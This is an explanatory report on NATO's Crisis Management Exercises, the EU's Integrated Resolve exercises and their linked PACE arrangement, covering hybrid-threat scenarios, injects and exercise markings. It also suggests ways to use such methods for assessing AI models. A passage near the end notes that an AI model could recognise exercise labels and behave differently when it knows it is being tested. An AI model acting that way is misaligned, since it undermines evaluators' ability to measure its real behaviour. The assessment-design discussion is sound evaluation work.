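# NATO and EU Crisis Management Exercises on Hybrid Threats, and Their Use for Joint AI Assessment

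## Hybrid threats and the NATO and EU exercises that rehearse them

NATO is a military alliance of 32 North American and European states, and the European Union is a political and economic union of 27. Both hold large crisis exercises in which officials respond to a fictional emergency using the procedures they would follow in a real one. NATO's is called the Crisis Management Exercise (CMX), and the EU's is now called EU Integrated Resolve (IR). Since 2017 the two organisations have linked their exercises through the Parallel and Coordinated Exercise (PACE) arrangement. The scenarios usually combine disinformation, cyber attacks and physical damage.

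That combination also concerns people who test artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities. An attacker could use the same model for both cyber attacks and influence operations (covert or deceptive efforts to change what people believe or do), but different specialists often assess the model for each use. NATO and the EU have long used crisis exercises to try to get similarly divided specialists to work on one problem together.

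### What makes a threat hybrid

A hybrid threat is a coordinated mix of hostile military and non-military acts that often stays below the level of open war. In *Hybrid threats*, the Council of the EU lists the usual means as information manipulation, cyber attacks, economic coercion, covert political manoeuvring, coercive diplomacy and threats of military force. The Council says attackers design these campaigns to be hard to detect and to stay below the level that a government might treat as an act of war. It acknowledges that definitions vary, and justifies this by saying that the threat keeps changing. *EU Hybrid Exercise 2018* (2018), from the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), uses a slightly wider definition that includes conventional military activity as well as threats of it. Both definitions cover acts by states and non-state groups.

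A hypothetical case shows how hard a hybrid attack can be to recognise. Ten days before an election in a small coastal country, ransomware locks the main port's booking system. Two days later, a ship's anchor severs an offshore power cable. Within hours, several hundred social media accounts share a forged ministry memo about a fuel shortage that the government is supposedly hiding. The national cyber agency sees the ransomware as the work of a familiar type of criminal gang, the coastguard blames a careless captain for the cut cable, and the ministry's press office treats the memo as a rumour to deny.

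Each of these offices has an ordinary explanation for the incident it handles, and that explanation may be correct, since ships do sometimes drag their anchors by accident. The three incidents are a hybrid threat only if one actor coordinated them for one purpose. The evidence for that is in their timing and the connections between them, which no single office is responsible for examining. An office that waits until its own incident looks alarming may still be waiting when the campaign ends.

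Borders add a further division, because the other end of the severed cable is in a neighbouring state with its own coastguard and police. The Council of the EU acknowledges that member states have primary responsibility for countering hybrid threats, so the EU as a whole depends on what national authorities notice and choose to pass on.

The EU's own instruments are also divided by specialism. It has one "toolbox" for countering foreign information manipulation, another for diplomatic responses to cyber attacks, and a separate blueprint for disruptions to critical infrastructure. Since 2022 a hybrid toolbox has served as the framework above them, but a framework may not be enough. *Not just an addendum* (2026), from the EU's in-house security think tank, EUISS, judged that Europe's work on resilience and preparedness remains fragmented and proposed a dedicated EU planning capability to coordinate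 it. Work between the EU and NATO is divided in a similar way. Their *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2026) lists seven standing "structured dialogues" between their staffs, including one on cyber and one on resilience, while staff discuss hybrid threats in a separate series of talks. There are good reasons for these divisions, because specialists need their own structures, but someone has to practise working across them.

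### Who decides in NATO and in the EU

NATO's political decisions are made by the North Atlantic Council, which has a representative from every ally and is chaired by the Secretary General. The Council decides by consensus rather than by vote, so in practice a proposal passes when no ally objects. A campaign that leaves room for innocent explanations is hard for the Council to agree on, because 32 governments can read the same ambiguous evidence in good faith and reach different conclusions.

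The EU has no single equivalent. Ministers of the member states meet in the Council of the European Union, and a committee of their ambassadors prepares most of its decisions. (The European Council is a separate body, made up mainly of heads of state or government.) The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation and runs EU programmes in fields such as energy, transport, health and civil protection. The EEAS works under the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs and handles foreign relations. An exercise based on the port example needs all three, because the power supply would involve the Commission, any public accusation against a foreign state would involve the EEAS, and the Council would make the political choices.

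NATO and the EU have 23 members in common. Four EU states are outside NATO, and nine NATO allies, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Türkiye, are outside the EU.

### How a command-post exercise works

CMX is a command-post exercise. The Hungarian Ministry of Defence's *Budapest Hosts Initial Planning Conference of NATO's Next Crisis Management Exercise* (2025) explains that this means there are no troop movements or activity in training areas. The crisis is simulated entirely through messages to players in offices and headquarters, who read reports, telephone one another, draft advice, hold meetings and make decisions.

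An exercise tests the procedures of a group called the training audience. A separate group, the directing staff, runs the exercise. Its members know the storyline in advance, release events on a schedule, and play the roles of those who are absent, such as journalists, company managers, and the governments of countries that are not taking part. Each fictitious event or message they release is called an inject. In the port example, the first inject might be a two-line email from the port operator to the cyber agency, and the second a coastguard report to a different ministry. The directing staff can then watch whether anyone connects the two, and how long it takes.

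Exercise play runs from a fixed start to a fixed end, which military planners abbreviate as STARTEX and ENDEX. An invented message could do real harm outside that period, particularly if it imitates a news report or a cyber alert, so exercise staff customarily label their messages as exercise material.

This vocabulary is common across NATO's exercises. The NATO Energy Security Centre of Excellence (2026) described a planning conference at which 49 participants worked on a table-top exercise due in Vilnius in November 2026. A table-top exercise is a simpler form in which players talk through a scenario together instead of working through it using their normal channels. The participants reviewed the draft scenario and its injects so that the training audience would have realistic matters to discuss. In larger exercises, NATO divides the roles among whole headquarters. *Exercise STEADFAST DAGGER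 2025 Begins* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes an exercise of the alliance's rapid reaction force that NATO's operational headquarters scheduled, a joint command in Naples conducted, and the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway directed. The roles are separated because people who know what will happen next cannot fairly show how they would have found out.

A command-post exercise can show who informed whom, what each office believed at a given hour and how long a decision took, but not whether engineers could have restarted the port, because nobody works on the actual port during the exercise.

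### NATO's Crisis Management Exercise

NATO has held its Crisis Management Exercise (CMX) since 1992. NATO said that in the 2025 exercise, the 24th, civilian and military staff in allied capitals, at NATO headquarters and in both strategic commands would practise the alliance's consultation and decision-making procedures. The commands are Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, and Allied Command Transformation, which works on its future forces, doctrine and training. No forces deploy. The Secretary General leads the exercise, and the players include members of the North Atlantic Council and national ministries.

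Governments also use the exercises for their own purposes. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2025) valued CMX25 partly because it tested Lithuania's response systems and plans. This is sensible because an ally cannot contribute to a consensus in Brussels until its own ministries have agreed on a position.

The November 2012 edition of NATO's CMX bears closely on the problem of divided specialists because it ran at the same time as Cyber Coalition, NATO's exercise for technical cyber defence teams, and used the same fictitious scenario. According to Eurasia Review's *NATO To Hold Annual Crisis Management Exercise And Cyber Coalition Exercise*, the scenario combined a growing danger of chemical, biological and radiological attack with large cyber attacks on NATO and on national infrastructure. Political representatives had to give direction based on advice from military authorities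 and technical cyber bodies. Finland and Sweden, then NATO partners but not yet allies, took part because some of the scenario was set near them. EEAS representatives also contributed, and EU cyber defence staff observed the technical exercise. NATO was thus linking technical and political players, with some EU presence, almost four years before it had any formal agreement with the EU on the subject.

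The 2012 exercise was the 18th, and NATO still called it annual. Seawaves (2023) counted the March 2023 edition as the 23rd. NATO held 18 exercises in the first 21 years and six in the 13 years that followed, so an official who spends three years in a post may now take part only once. Few participants will return for the next exercise, so what they learn has to be written into procedures.

Preparation for a CMX starts long before the exercise. More than 150 planners from NATO headquarters, the strategic commands and the member states met in Budapest from 11 to 13 November 2025 for the initial planning conference of the next CMX. According to the Hungarian Ministry of Defence, they examined the exercise's main objectives and set the direction of planning. The ministry gave no date for the exercise, but it is almost certainly CMX27, which the EU and NATO named in 2026 as NATO's part of the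 extended PACE programme. They gave the year, 2027, but no dates. If it is CMX27, planning began at least thirteen months before the exercise.

### From the Warsaw declaration to PACE

At NATO's Warsaw summit in July 2016, the President of the European Council, the President of the European Commission and the NATO Secretary General signed a Joint Declaration on cooperation between their organisations. Such a declaration does not commit anyone to a particular meeting or exercise. The councils of both organisations endorsed a common set of more detailed proposals on 6 December 2016, and a further set followed on 5 December 2017, bringing the total to 74.

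A key aim of those proposals was to synchronise crisis response better, and PACE was the means of practising this. The EU began PACE17 on 28 September 2017, less than ten months after the first set of proposals. It was the EU's first exercise of its crisis response tools against cyber and hybrid threats (EEAS, *EU launches exercise to test crisis management mechanisms*, 2017). Planners designed it to examine situational awareness, the EU's instruments against cyber threats, the speed of its crisis response, and its ability to communicate quickly and consistently. NATO's CMX17 began on 4 October, the day PACE17 ended.

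The Council of the EU describes PACE as joint exercises, but the EEAS explained more precisely in 2017 that each organisation conducts its own exercise independently, and that their staffs coordinate and take part in both.

In November 2018 the EU followed with EU HEX-ML 18 (PACE). "HEX" stands for hybrid exercise, and "ML" stands for multi-layered, because players also planned an EU security and defence mission from the political level down to the operational one. "PACE" marked the link to NATO, which ran a command-post exercise for its own staff in parallel. The exercise was meant to help officials discover what did not work, and the EEAS described the setting as "safe-to-fail".

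The Integrated Resolve name covers the later EU editions. A joint press release from the Council of the EU, European Commission and EEAS, *Hybrid threats* (2022), presented the 2022 exercise as one that the three institutions led together, and they shared the lead again in 2024. Official summaries of length can mislead, because they sometimes count preparation along with play. Lokmat Times, in *EU concludes wide crisis response exercise* (2024), carried an agency report that put IR24 at six months of planning and testing, although play began only in September and the EU announced the end on 25 October. For IR26, The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026) gave the dates from a Council statement. The main exercises since 2017 are these:

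| Exercise | Dates | Led by | Public theme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE17 | 28 September to 4 October 2017 | EU | Cyber and hybrid threats to the EU and its members | EEAS |
| CMX17 | 4 to 11 October 2017 | NATO | Crisis management, coordinated with PACE17 | EEAS |
| EU HEX-ML 18 (PACE) | 5 to 23 November 2018 | EU | Fast-moving hybrid crisis across borders | EEAS |
| EU Integrated Resolve 2020 | 2020, exact dates unconfirmed | EU | Unconfirmed | – |
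| EU Integrated Resolve 2022 | 19 September to November 2022 | Council, Commission and EEAS | Complex hybrid crisis inside and outside the EU | Council of the EU, European Commission and EEAS |
| CMX23 | 9 to 15 March 2023 | NATO | Complex civil-military crisis in a hybrid environment | Seawaves |
| EU Integrated Resolve 2024 | September to October 2024 | Council, Commission and EEAS | Hybrid crises inside and outside the EU | Lokmat Times |
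| CMX25 | 13 to 18 March 2025 | NATO | Complex civil-military crisis in a hybrid environment | NATO |
| EU Integrated Resolve 2026 | 19 October to 20 November 2026 | EU | Hybrid crisis inside and outside the EU | The Brussels Times |

The themes are so alike because officials publish little else about the exercises. NATO used the same phrase for its scenario in 2023 and in 2025, and ruled out media access to CMX25. The Council of the EU's *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) EU Integrated Resolve 2026 (EU IR 26)* (2026) sets out the rules of play for IR26 and went to the member states' ambassadors in May 2026. It is marked LIMITE, which restricts it to the EU institutions and national administrations. Outsiders can therefore find out when an exercise took place and who took part far more easily than what happened in it.

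The EU and NATO now hold their exercises further apart. In 2017 the EU's exercise ended on the day NATO's began. More recently the EU has held its exercise in the autumn of even years and NATO has held its own the following March, with more than four months between IR24 and CMX25. They have extended PACE to 2026 and 2027 on the same pattern, with IR26 followed by CMX27.

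## Running two organisations' exercises in parallel

PACE began as a two-year plan in which NATO would lead in 2017 and the EU in 2018. A NATO committee endorsed the concept in December 2016. The EU's Political and Security Committee, where ambassadors from the member states deal with foreign and security policy, took note of it on 9 February 2017.

The fullest public description is the Council of the EU's *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) for the EU PACE17 Parallel and Coordinated Exercise* (2017), a guide for the players. It is marked LIMITE, like the instructions for IR26, but the civil liberties group Statewatch has a copy online. Officials agreed the text on 13 July 2017, eleven weeks before play began, so it shows what they planned but not how well the exercise went.

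Under the PACE concept, each organisation sets the aims, scope and objectives of its own exercise. The non-leading organisation borrows elements from the leader's exercise so both crises take place in the same fictional world. Each makes its own decisions, and the Council of the EU wrote that PACE17 would fully respect the EU's "decision-making autonomy". Afterwards, each identifies its own lessons and shares its recommendations "to the extent possible". In practice, the leader supplies the larger exercise and the main scenario but has no authority over the other organisation's players.

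The EU's stated aim for PACE17 was better cooperation between its staff and NATO's, but many of the exercise's objectives were internal to the EU. The EU wanted to test whether the crisis arrangements of the Commission, the EEAS and the Council's secretariat worked together, and whether the three could exchange classified information securely. Players were also meant to use the EU Playbook, a protocol for countering hybrid threats that was barely a year old. An exercise merged with NATO's would have given the EU less opportunity to test these things.

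### PACE17 step by step

PACE17 was the second of three linked exercises. The first was CYBRID, a table-top exercise for EU defence ministers in Tallinn on 7 September 2017, and the third was NATO's CMX17.

Estonia ran CYBRID because it held the EU's rotating presidency. IBTimes UK (2017) reported that the ministers had 90 minutes to deal with an attack on a naval mission, in which criminal hackers combined cyber attacks with false stories on social media that provoked protests. The organisers made mock news videos to add realism, and NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, attended as an observer. Estonia's defence minister, Jüri Luik, said the aim was to show ministers that a fast-moving cyber incident could require quick political decisions, not to turn them into programmers.

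The planners of PACE17 intended to use the ministers' decisions in the exercise. According to the Council of the EU, the directing staff would "freeze" the outcome of the Tallinn meeting, jump forward in time, and release the ministers' political guidance to the players just before the EU exercise started three weeks later. This plan would involve ministers who could spare only an hour and a half, and officials would work from real ministerial guidance instead of guidance invented by a planner. But the ministers could not change their minds as the crisis developed, and the planners reserved the right to modify the guidance, presumably in case it did not suit the storyline.

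Both organisations also planned a lead-in, a period in which the directing staff releases events to build up the fictional crisis before anyone has to respond. NATO's ran from 1 September to 4 October, and its staff sent classified events to both NATO and EU players every day. The EU planned to add events from its own storyline and send them to both sets of players. The Council of the EU gave the start date of the EU's lead-in as 1 September in one passage and 23 September in two others. The most likely explanation is that EU players were due to start receiving NATO's events on 1 September and the EU's own on 23 September.

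Phase I of the EU's play was to run from 28 September to 4 October, with two overlapping storylines. One continued the cyber attack from CYBRID and was meant to put pressure on the EEAS crisis response system and involve the member states through Council committees. The other concerned oil shipping companies and was meant to activate both ARGUS, the Commission's rapid alert system, and Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the Council's arrangements for coordinating a crisis at political level. Planners expected the EEAS system to start first and do most of the interpreting of events. They could then see whether the other two systems worked with it.

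EU staff would keep receiving NATO's events throughout phase I, but only to prepare themselves. They were not to respond to the events or deal with NATO's players.

The two exercises would join on 4 October, at the start of CMX17, when the directing staff would give NATO's players the results of the EU's play as a set of new events. If the plan held, NATO's staff would face the consequences of choices EU officials had made, rather than a planner's guess at what the EU might do. This method requires the two organisations to share little secret information, because NATO's players need to know what the EU decided but not everything that led to the decision. Two teams assessing an AI model could do something similar. The cyber attack specialists could play out an intrusion in private, then pass only its results to the influence specialists as the starting point for their part.

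In phase II, from 4 to 11 October, both sets of players would receive the same classified events, and EU and NATO staff could deal directly with each other. The Council of the EU called this phase "free play". EU players were to respond to everything NATO released, and the working day grew from 09:00–17:30 to 07:00–21:00, including at the weekend.

| Dates in 2017 | Stage | What the planners intended | Contact between EU and NATO players |
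|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September to 4 October | NATO's lead-in | NATO sends classified events daily to both sets of players | None |
| 7 September | CYBRID | EU defence ministers give political guidance, which the directing staff freezes | None, although NATO's Secretary General observes |
| 23 to 28 September | EU's lead-in | The EU sends events from its own storyline to both sets of players | None |
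| 28 September to 4 October | Phase I | EU staff, national capitals and Council committees play the two EU storylines | None |
| 4 October | Start of CMX17 | The directing staff releases the EU's results to NATO's players as new events | Begins |
| 4 to 11 October | Phase II | Both sets of players receive the same events | Direct, between staff only |

The EEAS's public dates for PACE17 cover only phase I. According to the Council, the exercise continued until 11 October, so EU staff were due to spend a full week taking part in NATO's exercise.

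### Where the governments were missing

The member states were supposed to play only in phase I, when their capitals and their representatives on Council committees could respond to the EU's storylines. In phase II the directing staff would simulate both the member states and the Council.

The main reason was probably secrecy. NATO had classified its scenario, including the invented news reports, up to the level of secret, and would release it only to the EU's institutions. The Council of the EU gave this classification as the reason for splitting the exercise into two phases. Six of the EU's 28 members at the time were outside NATO, and an exercise in the Council needs all the members to take part.

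Some EU governments were also taking part in CMX17 as NATO allies, so from 4 October such a government could be playing itself in NATO's exercise while the EU's directing staff played it in the EU's. Nobody could have learned from this whether the government would take the same position in both organisations. Even in phase I, the Council of the EU had to remind these governments not to use or mention anything they knew from NATO's scenario. Some officials may therefore have had to respond to part of a crisis while pretending not to know about the rest.

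Simulated governments are also much easier to deal with than real ones. A member of the directing staff who plays a foreign ministry knows the storyline and can answer within minutes. A real ministry has to find out what has happened, consult other ministries and perhaps wait for a minister. It may then disagree with neighbouring countries about who was responsible. Much of the delay in a hybrid crisis is likely to arise at this stage, and phase II could not measure it.

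Some of the other limits were deliberate. The Council of the EU asked players to concentrate more on activating the crisis systems and working with other institutions than on solving the fictional crisis. It wanted to evaluate procedures rather than individuals. It also invited no partner countries or international organisations to observe, because PACE17 was a pilot project.

The pilot's design still let the EU rehearse its internal coordination with real governments, using material that they were all allowed to see. EU staff could then work with NATO on secret material for a week, and the organisers did not have to settle which of 28 governments could read it. If the week with NATO had gone badly, the EU would still have had the results of phase I.

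### The EU takes the lead in 2018

The EU took the lead in November 2018 with EU HEX-ML 18 (PACE). The EEAS's *Crisis preparedness* (2018) described it as the first crisis management exercise of this scale that the EU had led, and reported that in 2017 NATO had led while the EU ran a smaller exercise alongside. A senior European diplomat told the Brussels defence news site B2 that the EU was now mobilising its instruments and NATO was "the guest" (*A neighbor threatened with stability asks for help… Exercise*).

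For the first two weeks of the exercise, the EEAS planned a civilian and a military mission to help a fictional country outside the EU. Then, from 19 to 23 November, the EU and its member states responded to simulated hybrid attacks on their own territory, in fields including energy, health, shipping and cyber security. B2 reported that 14 Commission departments took part, together with the EU's border and police agencies and the ambassadors and military representatives of all 28 member states. The organisers relaxed the ban on outsiders. Norway, a NATO ally outside the EU, took part, and Switzerland sent observers.

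In both 2017 and 2018, only the lead organisation's governments took part. NATO's political exercise was the main event in 2017, and the EU sent staff into it without their governments. When the EU took the lead in 2018, its governments took part in the main week of the crisis, while NATO ran a command-post exercise for its staff. Each time, the partner's officials could exchange information and draft advice but could not commit anyone to a decision.

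A two-year rotation lets each organisation exercise its political level in turn, but it cannot test what happens when the EU's 28 governments and NATO's 29, most of which belong to both organisations, have to make decisions in both on the same afternoon.

### From Integrated Resolve 2022 to Integrated Resolve 2026

The later editions kept the structure of 2018. Integrated Resolve 2022 again began with planning for a military operation and a civilian mission, followed by a week of simulated hybrid attacks from 14 to 18 November. According to the Council of the EU and its partner institutions, 20 member states took part in this second phase, which included a debate among the member states' ambassadors and the activation of IPCR. In addition to the command-post exercise, the EU battlegroup, a multinational force led on this occasion by Greece, carried out a live military exercise based on the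 operation that the players had planned.

NATO's part in 2022 was PACE 2022, a table-top exercise held during the same five days. Staff from the two organisations coordinated at several levels and exchanged information about how each makes decisions. This sounds like less joint work than the plan for 2017, in which both staffs would spend a week responding to the same classified events. The comparison relies on a press release, which is thin evidence, but the release doesn't mention shared events or one organisation's results feeding into the other's exercise.

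Integrated Resolve 2024 ran from 30 September to 25 October, according to the EEAS's *EU Integrated Resolve 2024 Exercise* (2024). The Hungarian Ministry of Defence's *Hungary participates in EU-level crisis management exercise* (2024) dates the mission-planning phase to 30 September to 11 October and the hybrid phase to 21 to 25 October, so play stopped for more than a week in between. Hungarian officials played in both phases. Twenty-four member states took part, as did the United States and Norway, so at least two NATO allies from outside the EU saw directly how the EU handles a crisis.

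National accounts of the 2024 exercise help show how much a directing staff leaves out when it simulates a government. Hungary's team of exercise directors alone included officials from the defence, foreign and EU affairs ministries and the prime minister's cabinet office. Estonia fielded nine bodies, including its health and rescue boards, according to The Baltic Times' *EU practices dealing with massive hybrid attacks as part of crisis exercise* (2024). Priit Saar of Estonia's Government Office said that launching the EU's system for sharing emergency help had exposed bottlenecks and clarified who was responsible for what. One person answering emails on Estonia's behalf would have been very unlikely to find those bottlenecks.

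The 2024 exercise again linked EU and NATO staffs. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that it tested how the two organisations coordinate when managing a crisis in parallel. The site did not specify what NATO's staff did or whether the test went well.

The EU and NATO judged the 2024–2025 cycle a success when they extended PACE to IR26 and CMX27, but they gave no measure of that success. The paired exercises are now months apart, so the EU's results can no longer become NATO's opening events on the same day, as they were supposed to in 2017. The organisers could still do something similar by freezing the outcome of IR26 and releasing it at the start of CMX27, as they planned to do with the ministers' guidance from CYBRID, but neither organisation has said that it intends to.

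Planning for IR26 took most of a year. The specifications, which set the aims and the training audience, are dated 27 November 2025 in the register entry for the Council of the EU's *EU Integrated Resolve 2026 (PACE)* (2025). The instructions for players followed on 27 May 2026, almost five months before play began on 19 October. In 2017, the instructions came eleven weeks before play.

NATO's documented role in IR26 is in the planning. The EU and NATO reported that staff from both organisations helped plan IR26 and CMX27. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre also gave the EU's military staff its "360° Multi-Domain Setting", a background for exercise scenarios. This is closer cooperation than the EU's instructions describe for 2017, when EU planners had to build a separate storyline around NATO's classified one. If each side's planners now help prepare the other's exercise, they can choose events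 that matter to both.

NATO's activity during the five weeks of play is not publicly known. The joint report covers the period only up to May 2026. In its opening statement, as reported by The Brussels Times, the Council promised coordination with "international partners" but did not name NATO. The planning documents have PACE in their titles, so some parallel activity by NATO's staff is very likely. The 2018 and 2022 editions suggest a command-post or table-top exercise, but this is an inference.

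IR26 ended on 20 November 2026, and by early December neither organisation appeared to have published anything about its outcome. For the 2022 and 2024 editions, the EU announced the end of the exercise on or before its last day. Those announcements mostly covered who took part and which systems they used, so a similar one for IR26 would probably have revealed little about what went wrong.

### Would one joint exercise be better?

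The alternative to PACE would be a fully joint exercise, with one scenario, one directing staff and players from both organisations from the first day. Its great advantage is that it would test the first contact between them. In PACE17, EU and NATO players knew in advance that they could start talking to each other on 4 October, so no EU official had to judge whether a cyber attack on a few oil shipping companies was serious enough to justify a call to NATO, or risk calling too early. This may be one of the hardest decisions in a real hybrid campaign.

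A joint directing staff could also track a single piece of information from one organisation to the other and record where it stopped. When each organisation identifies its own lessons, both may blame the other for a message lost between them, or neither may report it.

One reason to hold separate exercises is secrecy. NATO's scenarios may reveal how the alliance would respond to an attack, so it has good reason to limit who reads them. A joint exercise would need a scenario that every participant could see, including the four EU states outside NATO. Planners would probably remove the most sensitive material, which would make the military side of the exercise less realistic. Another reason is the EU's autonomy. If the EU rehearsed only as a participant in NATO's crisis, it might never test the instruments that NATO lacks, such as the Commission's powers over energy and trade.

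Another, less obvious argument for PACE is that separate decisions are realistic. No body can decide for both NATO and the EU, so an exercise that merged their decisions would rehearse an arrangement that nobody could use. In a real crisis, the North Atlantic Council and the Council of the EU would each deliberate and decide, while their staffs tried to keep the two responses consistent.

Real governments have not played on both sides at once in any edition of PACE with a detailed public account, and this is therefore a greater weakness than the separation of the exercises. Outside exercises, governments do meet across the two organisations. The EU and NATO counted three joint meetings of the North Atlantic Council and the EU's Political and Security Committee between June 2025 and May 2026. Only one was formal, and it concerned the EU's military operation in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The other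 two, on moving troops across Europe and on support for Ukraine, were informal.

Such a meeting could be the centre of a better parallel exercise. Each organisation would keep its own scenario, secrets and decisions, but for one or two days both would respond to a short set of events that all their members were cleared to see. Ambassadors would then meet, as themselves, to compare their conclusions. The EU's storyline for PACE17 suggests that this is feasible, since its planners set it in the same fictional world as CMX17 and could still show it to every member state. The shared days would have to include less military detail, and NATO would have to accept that EU members outside NATO could see that part of its exercise.

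## Scenarios that combine disinformation, cyber incidents and physical crises

The EU's PACE17 storyline is the most detailed publicly available hybrid scenario from either organisation. The Council of the EU described the scenario's fictional world in the instructions to players.

### The fictional world of PACE17

The planners used real geography but invented the actors. The story centres on AIFOS, a fictional EU naval operation headquartered in Rome that has pursued migrant smugglers in the Mediterranean since 2015. AIFOS closely copies Operation Sophia, which the EU was running at the time, so players could draw on what they already knew about such operations.

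The EU has five opponents in the story:

| Actor | What the players know about it | Possible connection to Froterre |
|---|---|---|
| Froterre | A "quasi-democratic" state with growing military ambitions and advanced cyber weapons, which controls hackers and its national media | – |
| NEXSTA (Newborn Extremist State) | A terrorist group that wants a worldwide caliphate, has only basic cyber skills and is interested in hiring hackers | None stated |
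| Anti-Globalisation Group (AGG) | A movement that spreads propaganda on social media, sends spam, organises riots and sponsors NGOs in several EU countries | Some intelligence sources report funding from Froterre and other hostile countries |
| APT Manticore Wolf | A hacking group with a fast-growing ability to attack military targets | Some private cyber companies think its interests match Froterre's |
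| APT Chimera Wolf | A hacking group that specialises in industrial espionage, particularly in the oil sector | Some private cyber companies think its interests match Froterre's |

APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled hacking group that pursues chosen targets over a long period.

If someone disabled the communications of an AIFOS ship, Manticore Wolf would be the obvious suspect, but the players would still not know who it was working for. Froterre could have ordered the attack, NEXSTA could have paid for it, or the group could have acted for itself. The Council of the EU wrote that Froterre's use of proxies, groups that act on its behalf, makes it harder to establish who is behind an attack.

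Froterre may help fund the AGG, but so do other countries and anonymous donors who pay in cryptocurrency. Even proof that Froterre paid the group would show only that it supported the AGG, not that it ordered a particular riot. The evidence on the two hacking groups is weaker still, because it rests on whose interests the attacks seem to serve.

The planners made most of the clues point to Froterre but included no proof. When the exercise begins, neither the EU nor NATO has established whether the attackers are criminals, a state, terrorists or some combination. This uncertainty suits an exercise for political bodies, because ambassadors have to argue about how much evidence they need before they accuse a government.

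Disinformation makes each cyber attack more damaging. In the scenario, attacks have targeted critical infrastructure in many member states since August 2017, while social media posts claim that the EU and its members are unwilling and unable to cope. The posts are persuasive because the disruption is real. If the power fails, people can see that it has, and only the explanation is false. Another power cut a week later then seems to confirm that explanation. Officials who admit that they do not yet know who is responsible may be telling the truth, but they also sound unable to cope.

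Investigators may need weeks to identify an attacker, and a government can rarely stay silent that long. Jānis Sārts, who directs NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, gave a real example in Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026). He said a major online campaign began blaming Ukraine instead of Russia four hours after 19 drones arrived in Poland.

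PACE17 was a poor test of whether officials would notice a hybrid campaign, because the planners gave players the background before the exercise began, including intelligence reports that the false news was meant to support the cyber attacks. Anyone who had read it knew that the incidents were probably connected and had a short list of suspects. The coastguard in the example of the port, the cut cable and the forged memo has no such list. The exercise could still show how officials respond to a campaign they already suspect.

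### Working backwards from a procedure

Exercise planners usually choose the procedure they want to see in use, then look for an event that would trigger it. The two storylines of PACE17, A and B, illustrate this.

Storyline A had to involve the EEAS and the Council's committees, and a cyber attack on a naval operation concerns both. The operation is part of the EU's foreign and defence policy, which the EEAS handles, and the member states on the Council's committees will want a say in what happens to the ships they supply. The attack also raises a diplomatic question because the attacker is unknown, and the technical damage requires cyber specialists.

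That event might leave much of the Commission with little to do, so the planners wrote storyline B about oil shipping companies. Trouble in oil shipping affects energy supply, transport and private business inside the EU. The EEAS cannot handle all of that alone, so the Commission and the Council have reasons to start their own systems, ARGUS and IPCR. Manticore Wolf's hacking specialities suit storyline A and Chimera Wolf's suit storyline B, although the instructions do not name a culprit for either.

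The planners also made the oil companies' troubles overlap with the naval crisis, because otherwise the EEAS and the Commission could each have handled one crisis without talking to the other.

Working backwards avoids wasting players' limited time and ensures that they use the procedure. But if an event is strong enough to guarantee that a system starts, planners cannot learn whether weaker evidence would also have started it. Players may also guess what the planners expect. One remedy is to include decoys, such as a genuine accident that should not set anything off. The instructions for PACE17 do not mention decoys, although the planners could have hidden some in the list of events.

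Assessors of an AI model could plan in the same order. They would start with a decision somebody has to make, such as whether to delay the model's release, and then write events that produce the evidence needed to make it.

### One inject, from the event list to the player

Planners keep their injects in a master list that military staff call the MEL/MIL (main events list and main incidents, or injects, list). The PACE17 list is not public, so the event in this example is invented, but its format and route follow the Council of the EU's instructions.

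In storyline B, a tanker company tells the Commission's energy department that it has lost access to the system that tracks its ships. A member of the directing staff writes the message, which begins and ends with the word "EXERCISE" written three times. In between, the message lists the simulated originator (here the tanker company), the event number, and the date and time of release, followed by the text of the event.

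The directing staff must send each scenario message over the network that would normally carry it, so that a slow or awkward system delays players as it would in a real crisis. For example, a company's complaint would arrive by ordinary email and an intelligence report through a classified system.

The official who receives the message wants to know whether other companies have the same problem. She fills in a request for information, a form that states her question, its priority and the justification for it, and sends it to the body that would have the answer in a real crisis. If that body is taking part in the exercise, its own staff reply. Otherwise the directing staff reply in its name and may add incidents as they do so. Her question can therefore change what happens next, even in an exercise that runs from a list of planned incidents.

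Players had to copy the directing staff into every official electronic message, and the staff logged the senders, recipients and times. Using the log and the event's release time, the staff could work out how long the tanker company's news took to get from the Commission to the EEAS. The log would miss conversations in corridors, through which officials also learn things.

The word "EXERCISE", repeated three times, also went at the top of every page of every document. The sender could add a label after it to show the type of message. "DISTAFF EVENT" marked fictional content, "DISTAFF CONTROL" marked an instruction to players about how the exercise was run, and "DISTAFF EYES ONLY" marked a message meant only for the directing staff.

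The label "NO PLAY" marked a message as real. Without it, a player who had spent three days reading about invented attacks might mistake news of a real one for part of the exercise. Real emergencies always took priority over the exercise. Only the High Representative, Federica Mogherini, could use the label to end the exercise early, for instance because of an emergency. She or the senior officials of the EEAS, the Commission and the Council's secretariat who were conducting the exercise could suspend it temporarily. Limiting who could send such orders left little room for argument about whether they were genuine.

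The markings show that a message belongs to the exercise, but not whether it is true within the story. A forged ministry memo and a genuine one carry the same label, so players still have to judge which to believe. An AI model could infer from the word "EXERCISE" at the top of each message that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Assessors would probably have to show the labels only to human players and rely on technical barriers to keep the model's output within the exercise.

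Secrecy made the disinformation in PACE17 less realistic, because players had to read NATO's invented press reports in secure rooms. Officials normally see rumours on their phones or hear them from journalists. An exercise that delivers rumours through a secure terminal cannot show how late officials would hear them in a real crisis.

### NATO's exercise process

The EU's method resembles that of NATO's military commands. The commands' main manual, the publicly available *Collective Training and Exercise* (Bi-SCD 075-003, 2023), divides the work into four stages and allows up to 24 months for a complex exercise.

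| Stage | Who leads | What the stage settles | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Initiation | The officer scheduling the exercise | Main responsibilities, and the upper limit on ambition and resources | Exercise Initiation, a set of slides |
| 1. Specification | The officer scheduling the exercise | Detailed objectives, responsibilities and resources | Exercise Specification, the first document that binds the main participants |
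| 2. Planning | The officer conducting the exercise | The scenario, and how each activity will run | Exercise Plan |
| 3. Conduct | The exercise director, who runs the play for the officer conducting the exercise | Whether the exercise met its aims | Exercise Report |

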